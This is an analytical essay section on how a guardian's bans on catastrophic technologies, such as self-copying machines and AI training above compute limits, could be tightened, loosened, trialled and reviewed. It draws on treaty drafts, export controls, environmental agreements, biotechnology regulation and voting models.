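The draft favors restriction more strongly for individual projects. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so either country can stop one alone. Exemptions from the limit are easier to get. The technical body can allow training above it, such as for medical technology, if the Director-General considers it safe and neither country vetoes it. An exemption stands if the Council does nothing, whereas an emergency tightening lapses.

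An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Article III provides for a council of 15 states with the same 30-day emergency power, but a simple majority of the council can keep an emergency change in force. Article IV requires two thirds of the council to approve an exemption.

| Decision | Earlier web draft | November 2025 draft |
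|---|---|---|
| Keeping an emergency change after 30 days | Simple majority of a 15-member council | Consensus of the United States and China |
| Allowing an exemption above the training limit | Two thirds of the council | Director-General's approval, unless either country vetoes it |
| Amending the main text | No state objects | Consensus of the United States and China |

The web draft comes closer to making tightening easy and loosening hard. With all 15 members voting, eight could keep an emergency ban in place, but an exemption would take ten. Majority voting also protects better than consensus against a mistaken refusal. If each council member has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a justified ban, the ban lapses 19 per cent of the time when two members must agree, 79 per cent when 15 must, and about once in 30,000 cases when a majority of 15 is enough. The two countries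 may remain the only council members, according to MIRI's *Summary*, but under consensus every new member would add another veto.

For amendments to the main text, the web draft's *Article XIV* requires a third of the parties to support considering a proposal, and no party may vote against it. If the council recommends the proposal, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. Under this silence procedure, a state that does nothing counts as agreeing. This stops inattentive governments from blocking a change, but a single objection still blocks a tightening as well as a loosening. A guardian's rule could count silence as consent to tightening only, so that limits on catastrophic machines are not loosened because a government missed a deadline.

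### One-sided rules already in use

The US Entity List names foreign companies and people that exporters may not supply with certain goods without a licence. Under *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, published by BIS, the US export-control agency, a committee of four or five government departments adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote.

The Belfer Center counted 832 additions to the list between 2010 and 2020, a 420 per cent increase on the previous decade, which implies about 160 additions in the earlier one. In June 2023 the agency added 43 names and removed one, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Designates 43 Entities to Entity List* (2023). KPMG's *U.S. BIS removes entity, aliases from Entity List* (2025) reports another removal in November 2025, after commitments to improve compliance. These numbers are consistent with a rule that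 favours additions, but they don't show how many names are on the list by mistake. Foreign policy has also affected the pace of additions, which more recently slowed to its lowest since 2008, according to Koren's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*.

The committee's unanimity rule is less strict than it sounds, because a department that loses a vote can appeal to two higher committees, which can decide by majority, and then to the president. The committee must also regularly review whether names still belong on the list. A guardian's amendment process would have no president to appeal to, so a single refusal could keep a safe technology banned for much longer.

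The *Montreal Protocol*, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, allows faster changes to the limits on chemicals it already covers than to the list of chemicals. Parties can change existing limits through "adjustments". They must try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough if it includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. Adjustments bind every party, normally six months after the official notice, according to the text quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. Covering a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

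Adjustments take effect considerably faster than amendments. Parties agreed on adjustments in Vienna on 7 December 1995, and most of them took effect for all parties on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). In 1997 they agreed on both adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments took effect in about nine months, but the amendment needed 20 ratifications and took more than two years.

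The Montreal Protocol lets parties make binding adjustments without ratification, but only for chemicals it already covers. Adding a chemical requires a slower amendment that countries must ratify, even though it makes the treaty stricter. Parties have mostly used adjustments to phase out chemicals sooner, and people often describe them as a way to tighten the treaty quickly, but adjustments can also loosen it. In 2018 parties used one to permit a few more uses of some ozone-damaging chemicals, such as maintaining old fire-fighting equipment. The Protocol's record suggests that countries will accept binding changes without ratification if the changes stay within agreed subjects, but it provides little evidence about how well a rule that favours tightening would work.

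Article 4.11 of the Paris Agreement on climate change lets a country adjust its national target at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition". This wording favours tightening, but no body has to approve a change or can block a weaker target. In December 2020 Brazil left its target at a 43 per cent cut from 2005 emissions but raised its estimate of those emissions, so the target allowed about 1.6 billion tonnes in 2030 instead of 1.2 billion. After criticism, Brazil returned to roughly the original amount in 2023. Countries can also leave the agreement, as the United States has done twice. Nobody could escape a guardian's one-way rule by leaving, because the guardian would enforce its mandate on everyone.

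World trade law makes it easier to tighten a tariff commitment than to loosen it. A country that has promised to keep a tariff below a certain level may cut it further at any time. Before raising the ceiling, it must negotiate with its main suppliers under Article XXVIII of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), usually by offering them lower tariffs on other goods. If they can't agree, the country may raise the ceiling anyway, and the suppliers may withdraw concessions of about the same value. In 2012 Ukraine asked to renegotiate 371 tariff lines, but it dropped the plan two years later after many countries objected. In 2025 the United States raised many tariffs above its promised levels without using this procedure.

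A price works for tariffs because the countries that lose can receive roughly equal compensation, but nobody could compensate the world for the damage done by catastrophic machines. For technologies that could do only limited damage, a guardian's rules could let people loosen a ban by paying into a fund for anyone harmed. The payment would still discourage loosening somewhat, without giving every government a veto.

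### How mistaken bans accumulate

If people can easily impose bans but seldom lift them, safe technologies tend to end up under a ban and stay there. Suppose that each year people ban a given safe technology with probability *a* if it is free, and free it with probability *b* if it is under a ban. Let *x* be the chance that it is under a ban this year. Next year the chance is

x(1 − b) + (1 − x)a.

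Suppose a permitted technology is banned at rate a and a banned one is released at rate b. In the long run, the probability x that the technology is under a ban settles where bans and releases balance, xb = (1 − x)a, so x = a/(a + b). With a = 0.1 and b = 0.01, the technology is under a ban 91 per cent of the time, even though it was safe all along.

| Yearly chance of a mistaken ban (a) | Yearly chance of lifting it (b) | Share of time under a ban | Average length of a ban |
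|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 91% | 100 years |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 10 years |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 100 years |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 10 years |

In the first row, a technology that starts out free has a 63 per cent chance of being under a ban after ten years and an 82 per cent chance after twenty. The rates are illustrative, and 10 per cent a year is probably far too high for most technologies, but the long-run share depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*. If both rates were a hundred times lower, the share would still be 91 per cent. Getting halfway there would take about 630 years, but a guardian's mandate might well last that long.

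The model also assumes that people learn nothing from a technology while it is unrestricted. If they used it safely for some years, they might be less likely to ban it again. If a is 0.02 after a release instead of 0.1, the long-run share falls to 67 per cent. The formula is unsuitable for catastrophic technologies, since people may not survive a release long enough to restore the ban.

### Limiting the accumulation

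The simplest remedy is to make emergency bans expire unless a larger body confirms them. If nine in ten mistaken emergency bans fail to win confirmation, the chance of a lasting mistaken ban falls from 10 to 1 per cent a year. With b still at 1 per cent, the long-run share then falls from 91 to about 50 per cent. Confirmation should probably require a simple majority of the larger body, because under consensus a few mistaken vetoes could end a justified ban after a month.

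The rules must also prevent the official who imposed an emergency ban from repeating it indefinitely. The MIRI draft's provision on emergency changes does not forbid the Director-General from making the same change again on the thirty-first day. A guardian's rules could allow a second emergency ban on the same technology only if new evidence has appeared since the first.

Making every ban expire would go further, but it would expose justified bans to more votes. Suppose people renew a mistaken ban half the time and a justified one 99 per cent of the time. If bans last one year, safe technologies are banned 17 per cent of the time at a = 0.1, but a justified ban has a 63 per cent chance of lapsing within a century. If bans last ten years, that chance falls to about 10 per cent, but safe technologies are banned 67 per cent of the time.

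An amendment rule could instead require a larger majority each time a ban is renewed, perhaps rising from a simple majority to 60 per cent after ten years and two thirds after twenty. This assumes that the evidence against a dangerous technology will get stronger with time, which may not happen under an effective guardian. If nobody has built a self-copying machine for twenty years, there have been no accidents, and younger voters may wonder why the ban exists. The rule would then end some bans because they had worked. It suits technologies that could do only limited damage, where people could recover from lifting a ban by mistake.

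A cap on the number of bans would make people compare dangers, because once the mandate reached a limit of, say, twenty, they would have to drop one ban before adding another. But if twenty-one technologies were catastrophic, the cap would leave one of them unbanned. It would also encourage broad wording, since one ban on "any self-copying system" takes fewer places than separate bans on machines, bacteria and software. Opponents of a future ban could also fill the list with trivial ones to block it. A cap on only unconfirmed emergency bans would do less harm, because the larger body could always make room by confirming one.

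### Deciding what counts as loosening

If loosening a ban takes two thirds of the vote and tightening it only a majority, people who want to loosen it have a strong reason to present the change as something else. Under the web draft, an exemption from the training limit needed two thirds of the council, but a majority could change the definitions and methods behind the limit. Nine members who failed to win an exemption for one medical project could instead try to raise the limit for everyone, which was a larger loosening but needed fewer votes. A related way around the rule is to first change which amendments need two thirds, then loosen the ban by majority vote.

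Judging a change by what it newly permits or forbids makes it harder to disguise, but many changes permit some things and forbid others. Suppose an amendment raises the threshold for banning self-copying machines from 90 to 95 per cent, but also ends an exemption for machines in orbit. A machine on Earth that gathers 92 per cent of each copy's mass becomes legal, while some machines in orbit become illegal.

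The safest approach is to treat a mixed change as a loosening, or to vote on its parts separately. The Entity List's rule comes close to the first option, since the committee needs unanimity to modify an entry in either direction. This makes routine upkeep harder, because every department must agree even to a change that only keeps an existing restriction working. For example, one listed company, Tenco Technology, changed its name in 2022 and again in 2024, and Koren reports that the agency modified the entry each time.

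The words "add" and "remove" don't show whether a change tightens or loosens controls. The same American committee also keeps a list of trusted foreign buyers, for which the voting rules are reversed (CustomsMobile, *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*). Adding a buyer requires unanimity because it relaxes controls, while removing one requires a majority. The agency can also change the reach of the Entity List without adding or removing names. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones, which according to Koren covered an estimated 20,000 companies in China alone. It then suspended the extension for a year after a summit between the American and Chinese presidents, and the unanimity rule for removing a name did not prevent this loosening.

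Changes to technical definitions are harder to classify as tightening or loosening. In 1995 the parties to the Montreal Protocol lowered methyl bromide's official ozone-depleting potential from 0.7 to 0.6, as recorded in *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. Each tonne now counted for less, but the permitted tonnage hardly changed, because methyl bromide had its own limit, based on past use, and past use counted for less too. If several chemicals had shared one limit, the same correction would have let countries use more methyl bromide. Someone has to work out such effects before anyone can tell how many votes a change needs.

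Even a perfect test of what a change permits would not show whether the change makes people safer. Suppose officials use the fast route to ban all engineered viruses, including one designed to spread immunity to natural pandemics. The ban is plainly a tightening, but if the yearly risk of a catastrophic pandemic is 0.1 per cent with that virus and 0.3 per cent without it, a fifty-year ban raises the total risk over that period from about 5 to about 14 per cent. Lifting the ban later would not bring back anyone who died in the meantime, so the harm from this mistaken tightening would be irreversible too.

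The MIRI draft makes some allowance for this by listing safety evaluations among the activities that can be exempted. A guardian's rule could similarly send a proposed ban to the slow route if it would block an important defence. But a dangerous technology would remain unrestricted during the slow route, and its makers would have an incentive to call it a defence. It might be better to let the emergency ban take effect and require the larger body, before confirming it, to consider which threats the ban stops people from defending against.

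## Staged and reversible trials of a relaxed ban

A trial relaxation loosens the ban in one place, on a small scale and for a fixed time, which can supply some of the evidence that an effective ban prevents people from gathering. It ends automatically unless people vote to confirm it, so they keep most of the option value of waiting while they learn. This works only if the ban can be restored. The guardian can always stop people from building more machines, but removing existing machines may be much harder.

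### From a sealed building to a confirming vote

For self-copying machines, a trial relaxation could have three stages followed by a vote. The figures are illustrative.

| Stage | What must happen first | Size limit | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained test | Voters approve the whole schedule | Ten machines in a sealed building | Two years |
| Limited site | No machine has escaped, and inspectors have found every copy | Ten machines on one island | Five years |
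| Wider use | Operators have cleared the island in an unannounced drill | 100 machines at each of ten sites | Ten years |
| Confirming vote | Operators have removed all machines and published all results | Whatever voters choose | The ban stays if the vote fails or never takes place |

The guardian would enforce the ban again at the end of each stage, even if the next stage was due to start a month later. Operators would therefore have to practise removing their machines while there were still only a few. The confirming vote would also take place with the ban back in force, and would need the same majority as any other loosening.

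Outsiders should be able to check whether the conditions for starting a stage have been met. If the rule required only "satisfactory results", whoever judged the results would decide whether the stage could start, and the operators would press them to be lenient.

A trial is itself risky. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the machines are catastrophic. If they are, there is a 5 per cent chance that they escape during the trial, and if they don't escape, a 90 per cent chance that the trial reveals the danger. If voters confirm the relaxation whenever a trial reveals no danger, the chance of releasing catastrophic machines, by escape or by vote, is about 0.15 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if they had lifted the ban outright. About a third of that 0.15 per cent comes from escape during the trial. If catastrophic machines were certain to escape, the trial would give no protection.

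### What a guardian can take back

Temporary permissions often outlast their dates because an official has to end them and finds it easier not to. A guardian would shut the machines down when the permission expired, without anyone having to decide, so an operator would gain nothing by lobbying a minister or ignoring the deadline. That makes the return to the ban far more credible than a government's promise, at least for ordinary equipment such as a reactor or a chip factory, which is large, stays in place and doesn't multiply.

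People will still know what they learned during a trial after it ends. This is a serious problem for a government, since a rival could use published designs after the permit had lapsed. It matters less with a guardian, which can stop anyone from using them. But engineers might learn to build a self-copying machine that gathers 89 per cent of each copy's mass from its surroundings, which is just below the ban's threshold and probably almost as dangerous. Restoring the old ban word for word would not stop them, so people would also have to lower the threshold.

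Machines that copy themselves may be impossible to recall. If one escaped and their number doubled each day, the guardian would have to find them all within days. Very small or buried ones might be hard to find even with worldwide surveillance.

Better design can provide more time, though some safeguards help less than they seem to. If copying stopped after ten generations, one escaped machine could still become about 53 million in thirty days, because the early generations would go on copying. If each machine could also make only two copies in its lifetime, there could never be more than 2,047 machines. Even then, if one copy in a million lacked these limits, there would be about a 0.2 per cent chance of such a copy appearing before the copying stopped.

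In a safer design, each machine would need a part that the machines cannot make, such as a chip from a single factory. If 500 chips existed, at most 500 machines could work, and the guardian would only have to watch the chips.

A recall cannot undo harm that has already happened. If the trial machines poisoned the island's only water supply, removing them on time would not bring back anyone who had died.

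### What a clean trial proves

Trials follow the same arithmetic as repeated votes. If each trial has the same independent probability p of failing, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A higher failure rate would make a clean run less than 5 per cent likely, so statisticians call 3/n the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 clean trials the bound is 1 per cent, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million clean trials.

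If each copying counts as a trial, ten machines that each make one copy a day would provide 18,250 trials in five years on the island. If none of those trials failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about one in 6,000. Ten machines would take about 820 years to reach three million trials. A thousand machines could do it in a little over eight years, but a failure among that many would be harder to contain.

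Even a failure rate of one in a million copyings might be far too high. If 10,000 machines later copied themselves every day, that rate would mean three or four failures a year. To show that the chance of any failure in later use is below 1 per cent, a trial would need about 300 times as many copyings as that use, all without a failure.

Trials without failures are not enough on their own to show that relaxing the ban is safe. Most of the confidence has to come from understanding why a failure would not happen or would not spread. For example, if every machine needs a chip from one factory, engineers can concentrate on whether a machine could ever work without that chip.

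Trials can also test safeguards separately. Suppose a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail together, and each fails once in a hundred times. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times. About 300 clean tests of each safeguard would support the 1 per cent figures, so 900 tests could replace the three million needed to test the combined failure rate directly. But if one faulty software update could disable all three, and such an update had a one in 10,000 chance of reaching a machine, the risk would be a hundred times higher than the one in a million estimate.

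Near-misses can reveal this kind of shared cause. If safeguards fail independently, each 1% of the time, 10,000 copyings should produce about a hundred failures of any one safeguard, and about one case where a particular second safeguard fails too. Twenty such cases would be strong evidence that the two safeguards' failures are linked, even if no machine had escaped. The rules should specify in advance which near-misses end a trial, because operators will be tempted to explain them away. Inspectors should also plant a few faults to test the sensors, since a trial that reports no near-misses may have broken ones.

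### Dangers that appear only at scale

Some dangers come from interactions between machines, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of machines. Ten machines make 45 pairs, while 10,000 at one site make about 50 million. Suppose each pair has a one-in-a-million chance per year of exchanging a faulty instruction that disables their limits. Five years with ten machines on the island would have about a 0.02 per cent chance of revealing this. The wider trial, with 100 machines at each of ten sites for ten years, would have about a 39 per cent chance. A single site with 10,000 machines would have about 50 such failures every year.

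Other dangers appear only above a threshold. A gene drive is a genetic change that animals pass on to more of their offspring than usual, so that it spreads through a wild population. The World Health Organization's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021) describes one kind that should spread only if the modified insects exceed a certain share of the local population, probably at least a quarter. If researchers released fewer in a trial, the change would tend to die out, and they would learn little about what happens above the threshold.

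A short trial can also miss slow effects. People might close their mines once the machines supplied enough metal, and discover the danger of depending on the machines only when something went wrong ten years later. Smaller increases between stages would help with interactions and thresholds, but not much with effects that take decades. The last increase in the schedule above could be the largest, if voters went from 1,000 machines to no limit. They could instead confirm a new limit of, say, 5,000.

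### Recombinant DNA

Biologists have already imposed and then relaxed limits on a technology that they feared might spread irreversibly. Recombinant DNA techniques transfer genes between species, for example from a person into a bacterium. In 1974 a committee under Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily postpone certain experiments until they understood the hazards better. In February 1975, 150 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar in California and recommended going ahead with most experiments under suitable containment, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

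On 23 June 1976, Donald Fredrickson, the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), issued binding guidelines for NIH's own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). According to the summary of NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations and prohibited some experiments altogether, including deliberate release into the environment. For the rest, they combined four levels of physical containment with biological containment. Some experiments required bacteria that depended on nutrients scarce outside the laboratory, much like a machine that needs a chip from one factory.

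The first major relaxation, in December 1978, lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted those that seemed least hazardous. Part of the evidence came from a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, where experts agreed that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that adding foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. This was mainly an argument about mechanism, so it did not require three million clean trials. NIH did not propose its plan for risk-assessment experiments until April 1979, although Talbot says such experiments supported some of the changes over the years.

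Before deciding, NIH mailed the proposal to more than 2,500 people, allowed 60 days for comment and received 170 responses. The health department's top lawyer also chaired a public hearing. The 1978 guidelines allowed anyone to suggest a revision to them. An advisory committee discussed the suggestion in public and voted, and a federal official decided. NIH then revised the guidelines about every three months.

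Certain experiments with more than 10 litres of culture needed the NIH director's approval, a rule that resembled a size limit on a trial of a relaxed ban. NIH approved several industrial proposals, including one to make human insulin. The Federal Register (1994) still listed experiments above 10 litres as a separate category.

By 1983 scientists had produced millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard, according to Talbot, who worked at NIH. If the number was three million and the clones counted as independent trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate would be about one per million clones. But many of the clones shared the same harmless bacterium, and laboratories kept them contained, so this record is weak evidence about the risk of releasing other organisms.

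Formally, NIH could have tightened the guidelines again at any quarterly revision. No hazard appeared, so nobody found out how hard that would have been. Talbot lists the main changes made between 1978 and 1982 as more exemptions, lower containment, fewer prior approvals and a simpler layout. None of the relaxations ended automatically. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, but none reached the floor of either chamber, so companies without federal funding followed the guidelines voluntarily. By 1983, 51 of them had registered safety committees with NIH, but NIH could not have ordered them to stop if a danger had emerged.

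### Gene-drive mosquitoes

Researchers hope to use gene drives against malaria by reducing the number of mosquitoes or making them unable to carry the parasite. The World Health Organization recommends four phases for modified mosquitoes in general. Researchers start in laboratories and indoor cages, then move to large outdoor cages or small isolated sites. The third phase is larger open releases, and the fourth is routine use with continuing surveillance. National authorities approve each move to a new phase of testing, and researchers may have to repeat a phase before moving on.

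These phases don't work as well for gene drives that persist and can spread from a handful of insects. A few mosquitoes that escaped from an outdoor cage could establish the change in the wild, so the World Health Organization advises regulators to treat such a cage as the first stage of release. It describes field testing as a series of expanding releases, with the strictest decision made before any mosquito leaves the indoor laboratory. It also suggests considering a self-limiting version first. It notes that stopping after the first small release might even be undesirable, because researchers would miss the long-term effects. A trial relaxation works in nearly the opposite way, since it ends unless people decide to continue it.

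In *Considerations for first field trials of low-threshold gene drive*, Connolly, Burt and colleagues (2024) discuss reversing a release of gene-drive mosquitoes by introducing mosquitoes that resist the drive, adding a second genetic change that blocks it, or using insecticide. They call these methods theoretical, and a guardian's designers should not count on them until someone has shown that they work outdoors.

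An island isolates a trial only partly, because ships, aircraft and high-altitude winds can carry mosquitoes to the mainland. A gene drive may also behave differently in an isolated population. Connolly and colleagues suggest islands in Lake Victoria as a compromise, since their ecology is closer to the mainland's. The same trade-off would apply to a trial of self-copying machines, because a barren mid-ocean island would be safe but would not show how the machines behave near cities and farms.

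Connolly and colleagues, some of whom develop gene drives, also argue that regulators have often approved irreversible releases of other organisms without requiring isolation or a means of reversal. Between 1981 and 1995, for example, people released a South American wasp 125 times in 22 African countries to control an insect that damages cassava. Regulators relied on risk assessments before such releases, much as NIH relied on an argument about mechanism. These releases are a reasonable precedent for organisms that could do limited damage. A record of successful releases is weaker support for a technology that could kill everyone, because no one would survive to record a failure.

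According to *Common questions about gene drive* (2026) by Target Malaria, a research consortium, all gene-drive research was still taking place in laboratories in March 2026, and the consortium hoped to begin field trials in an African country by 2030. A later report, UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*, says that nobody had yet released gene-drive mosquitoes anywhere.

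Target Malaria has released modified mosquitoes without a gene drive, and the authorities in Burkina Faso shut down one of these trials. On 11 August 2025 the project released about 16,000 males in a village there (Kupferschmidt, 2025, *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*). Their modification makes almost all of their offspring male. Two national agencies had approved the release in July and the village had agreed to it, according to Target Malaria. A week after the release, the authorities sealed the project's facilities (on 18 August, according to APAnews' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project*). They ordered all samples destroyed and treated the released males with insecticide (Nakkazi, 2025, *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa’s malaria research*). They later terminated the project, citing biosafety risks, limited impact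 and scientific sovereignty.

A government can evidently withdraw permission within days, but this was an easy case because the mosquitoes had no gene drive. The modification should therefore become rarer with each generation even if nobody intervenes. If the mosquitoes had carried a drive that spreads from a few survivors, spraying one village might have achieved nothing. Destroying the samples also destroyed some of the evidence the trial was meant to produce. A guardian's rule should require that records and harmless samples be kept when a trial ends early, so that nobody has to repeat the risk to learn the same thing.

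### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Many countries forbid scientists from growing human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. A British government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended this limit in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990. At about 14 days, a line appears that marks the future body's head-to-tail axis, and soon afterwards the embryo can no longer split into twins.

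For decades the limit hardly constrained anyone, because embryos did not survive that long in the laboratory. In 2016 two research teams kept some alive for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit. In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, a professional body whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed longer culture from its list of prohibited work without setting a new maximum. It called for public discussion and said that review committees could consider individual proposals if they had broad public support and local law allowed them.

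The evidence for this change was that longer experiments had become feasible and might explain early miscarriages and birth defects. It did not address the original objection, which was about how people ought to treat embryos. A trial can show whether self-copying machines escape, but not whether a 20-day embryo deserves protection. Trial relaxations therefore suit bans based on a prediction much better than bans based on a moral judgment.

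The text of the revision was easy to reverse, since the society could restore the prohibition in its next edition, and the revision left national laws unchanged. It would be a poor model for a guardian's mandate. If voters removed a limit without setting a new one, no national law would stop anyone unless the guardian enforced that law too. The case also suggests that people may support a ban on a technology while nobody can build it and they give up nothing, then change their minds once it works, without any new evidence that it is safe.

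### Interests that form around a permitted use

Burkina Faso's government could stop its trial quickly, partly because no industry depended on the mosquitoes. Recombinant DNA would have been harder to give up by the mid-1980s, when companies were selling insulin made with it. The embryo guidelines came from a society of researchers, some of whom wanted to do the longer experiments. These three cases suggest, but don't prove, that a permission is easiest to withdraw before anyone earns a living from it.

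A guardian would stop the beneficiaries of a trial from defying the ban's return, but they could still campaign and vote against it. After ten years, a thousand self-copying machines might supply several countries with cheap metal. Many voters would then refuse to give up the metal to avoid a danger that had not appeared, even if the trial had proved very little. To limit this pressure, the rules could forbid operators to supply anything essential during a trial and require them to set aside money beforehand to remove the machines and retrain their workers.

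Some companies also benefit from the ban. If a single near-miss ended a trial, a mining company that feared the competition could end it by causing one. Investigators should therefore be able to recommend repeating a stage if they find sabotage. But each repeat adds another chance of escape. If catastrophic machines have a 5 per cent chance of escaping in each trial, and no trial reveals the danger, the chance of an escape over five trials is about 23 per cent. Limits on how often a failed proposal may return should therefore count trials as well as votes.

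## Periodic review and what happens when no decision is reached

A periodic review sets dates on which people must reconsider each ban, including bans that nobody thinks to question. Limits on how often a failed proposal may return do not address those bans. Reviews often end without a decision, so an amendment rule also needs a default outcome. One option is a sunset clause, under which a ban lapses on a set date unless people renew it.

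### Four defaults, and who gains from deadlock

If a review ends in deadlock, the ban on self-copying machines could stand, lapse, narrow to its core prohibitions, or pass to another body for a decision. Whichever outcome is the default, people who prefer it have a reason to cause a deadlock.

| Default | Who gains from blocking a decision | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The ban stands | People who want to keep it, such as a competing mining company | Wrongful retention |
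| The ban lapses | People who want to build the machines | Wrongful release |
| The ban narrows to a core | People who want roughly that core | A core that drafters chose before the evidence existed |
| Another body decides | Whoever expects that body to agree with them | The first review becomes a formality |

If the ban lapses unless two thirds of 193 states vote to renew it, 65 states can end it by refusing. If renewal needs only a simple majority, 97 states must refuse. The ban can also lapse by accident, for example if a war prevents the review meeting.

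A middle option is to narrow the ban after a deadlock instead of keeping all of it or letting it lapse. For example, the guardian might go on forbidding only machines that can work without a factory-made chip. This would give people at both extremes some reason to compromise. But if every deadlock narrowed the ban again, a determined minority could dismantle it by repeatedly blocking a decision. If each deadlock removed half of what the ban covered, five in a row would leave about 3 per cent.

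Passing the decision to another body can reverse the result. In the American presidential election of 1824, Andrew Jackson won the most electoral votes but not a majority, so the decision went to the House of Representatives, which chose John Quincy Adams. If deadlocks under a guardian went to a panel of engineers, people who expected the panel to favour the machines would have a reason to block every decision until it took over.

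What should happen to a ban when a review reaches no decision depends on how the possible harm from the banned machines compares with the loss from going without them. If a catastrophe would be a million times worse than that loss, the ban should stand, because voters should lift it only if they are almost certain that doing so is safe, and a deadlocked electorate is far from certain. If the harm and the loss are about equal, it is reasonable to let the ban lapse. One mandate could therefore use different defaults for different technologies.

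### How a bad default helps the proposer

In an earlier example, a company that wanted as many self-copying machines as possible could get voters to approve 199, even though they would ideally have allowed 100, because their only alternative was zero. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal worked out the general version, now known as the setter model, in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). One person, the setter, makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, and if voters reject it, they get the default.

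If voters' ideal limit is v and the default is d, they accept any proposal closer to v than d is. The acceptable proposals therefore lie between d and 2v − d, and the setter picks whichever of them it likes best. With v at 100, the results are:

| Default limit | Result if the setter wants as many machines as possible | Result if the setter wants as few as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the ban stands) | 199 | 0 |
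| 50 | 149 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 150 | 150 | 51 |
| 1,000 (the ban lapses) | 1,000 | 0 |

The further the default is from what voters want, the more a setter can extract from them. Surprisingly, a sunset clause can lead to a total ban, as the bottom row shows. Voters who fear a thousand machines will accept a limit of zero, even though they would rather have a hundred. A sunset clause can therefore cause wrongful retention if opponents of the technology write the renewal.

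A supermajority requirement helps only when voters can tolerate the default, the limit that applies if no proposal passes. If voters' ideal limits are spread evenly between 0 and 200 machines and the default is zero, a company that proposes the limit can get almost 200 machines under majority rule but only about 133 under a two-thirds rule. If the default is 1,000, every voter prefers a total ban to the default, so even a unanimity rule would not stop a proposer who wanted a ban.

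The model assumes that voters get one offer. If they could expect a better one next year, they might refuse 199 machines and wait, but they could hardly do so if the next review were 25 years away. Long intervals between reviews therefore strengthen the setter. The setter has less power if others can put rival proposals to the vote. In Switzerland, parliament can put a counter-proposal on the same ballot as a citizens' initiative, and voters who approve both also choose which they prefer. A review of a guardian's ban could work the same way.

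### Bans that stand until people lift them

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to ban commercial whaling. It set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season and promised a comprehensive assessment by 1990, after which it would consider other limits, according to its *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*. Changing the limits takes three quarters of the members voting, according to the treaty text in Overheid.nl's *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst* (1946). The members therefore had to consider a change but did not have to reach a decision, and without one the limits would stay at zero.

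The 1990 date passed with the ban still in place. In July 1992 members agreed to continue it until at least the following April, and the Los Angeles Times' *World Ban on Whaling to Continue* (1992) reported that the decision seemed to bring a return to whaling closer. In 1994 the Commission accepted a cautious formula for calculating catches, but it has never used the formula to allow commercial whaling.

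The International Whaling Commission's ban on commercial whaling was still in force after the Commission met in Hobart in autumn 2026. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed a resolution opening a path back to commercial whaling, but Grenada withdrew it on the last day, as Elizabeth Claire Alberts (2026) reports in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*. If all 89 members voted, 23 could keep the ban in place. Whether keeping it is wrongful retention is disputed, because some governments would object to killing whales whatever an assessment of their numbers showed.

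The three-quarters threshold also blocks stricter protection. A proposal for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic, first made in the late 1990s, fell four votes short in Hobart, according to dpa's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*. Supporters such as Finland and Luxembourg were absent.

Countries could escape the ban on commercial whaling by filing an objection or leaving the International Whaling Commission, options that a guardian would not offer. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union filed objections, and those of Norway and Russia still stand, according to the Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*. Japan withdrew its objection in stages in 1987 and 1988, then left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. These options probably reduced the pressure to change the ban. Under a guardian, countries that opposed a limit could only press for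 a change to the mandate.

The rules for changing the Antarctic mining ban give countries more reason not to block a change. The Madrid Protocol, a 1991 agreement on protecting the Antarctic environment, forbids all mineral-related activity except scientific research. Article 25 allows any country with a vote on Antarctic affairs to call a review conference from 2048, a date often mistaken for the ban's expiry. Until then, those countries can change the ban only by unanimous agreement.

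A review conference could adopt a change by a majority of all parties, including three quarters of the 26 states that had a vote in 1991. The change would take effect only after three quarters of the current voting states, including all 26 of those from 1991, had ratified it. The mining ban would also continue unless binding rules were in force for deciding whether mining was acceptable and on what conditions.

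Any of the 26 could still block an adopted change by refusing to ratify it. But if the change has not taken effect within three years, any party may give notice and leave the Protocol two years later. A country that wanted to mine could be free of the ban in about 2053, so blocking a popular change risks losing the ban altogether.

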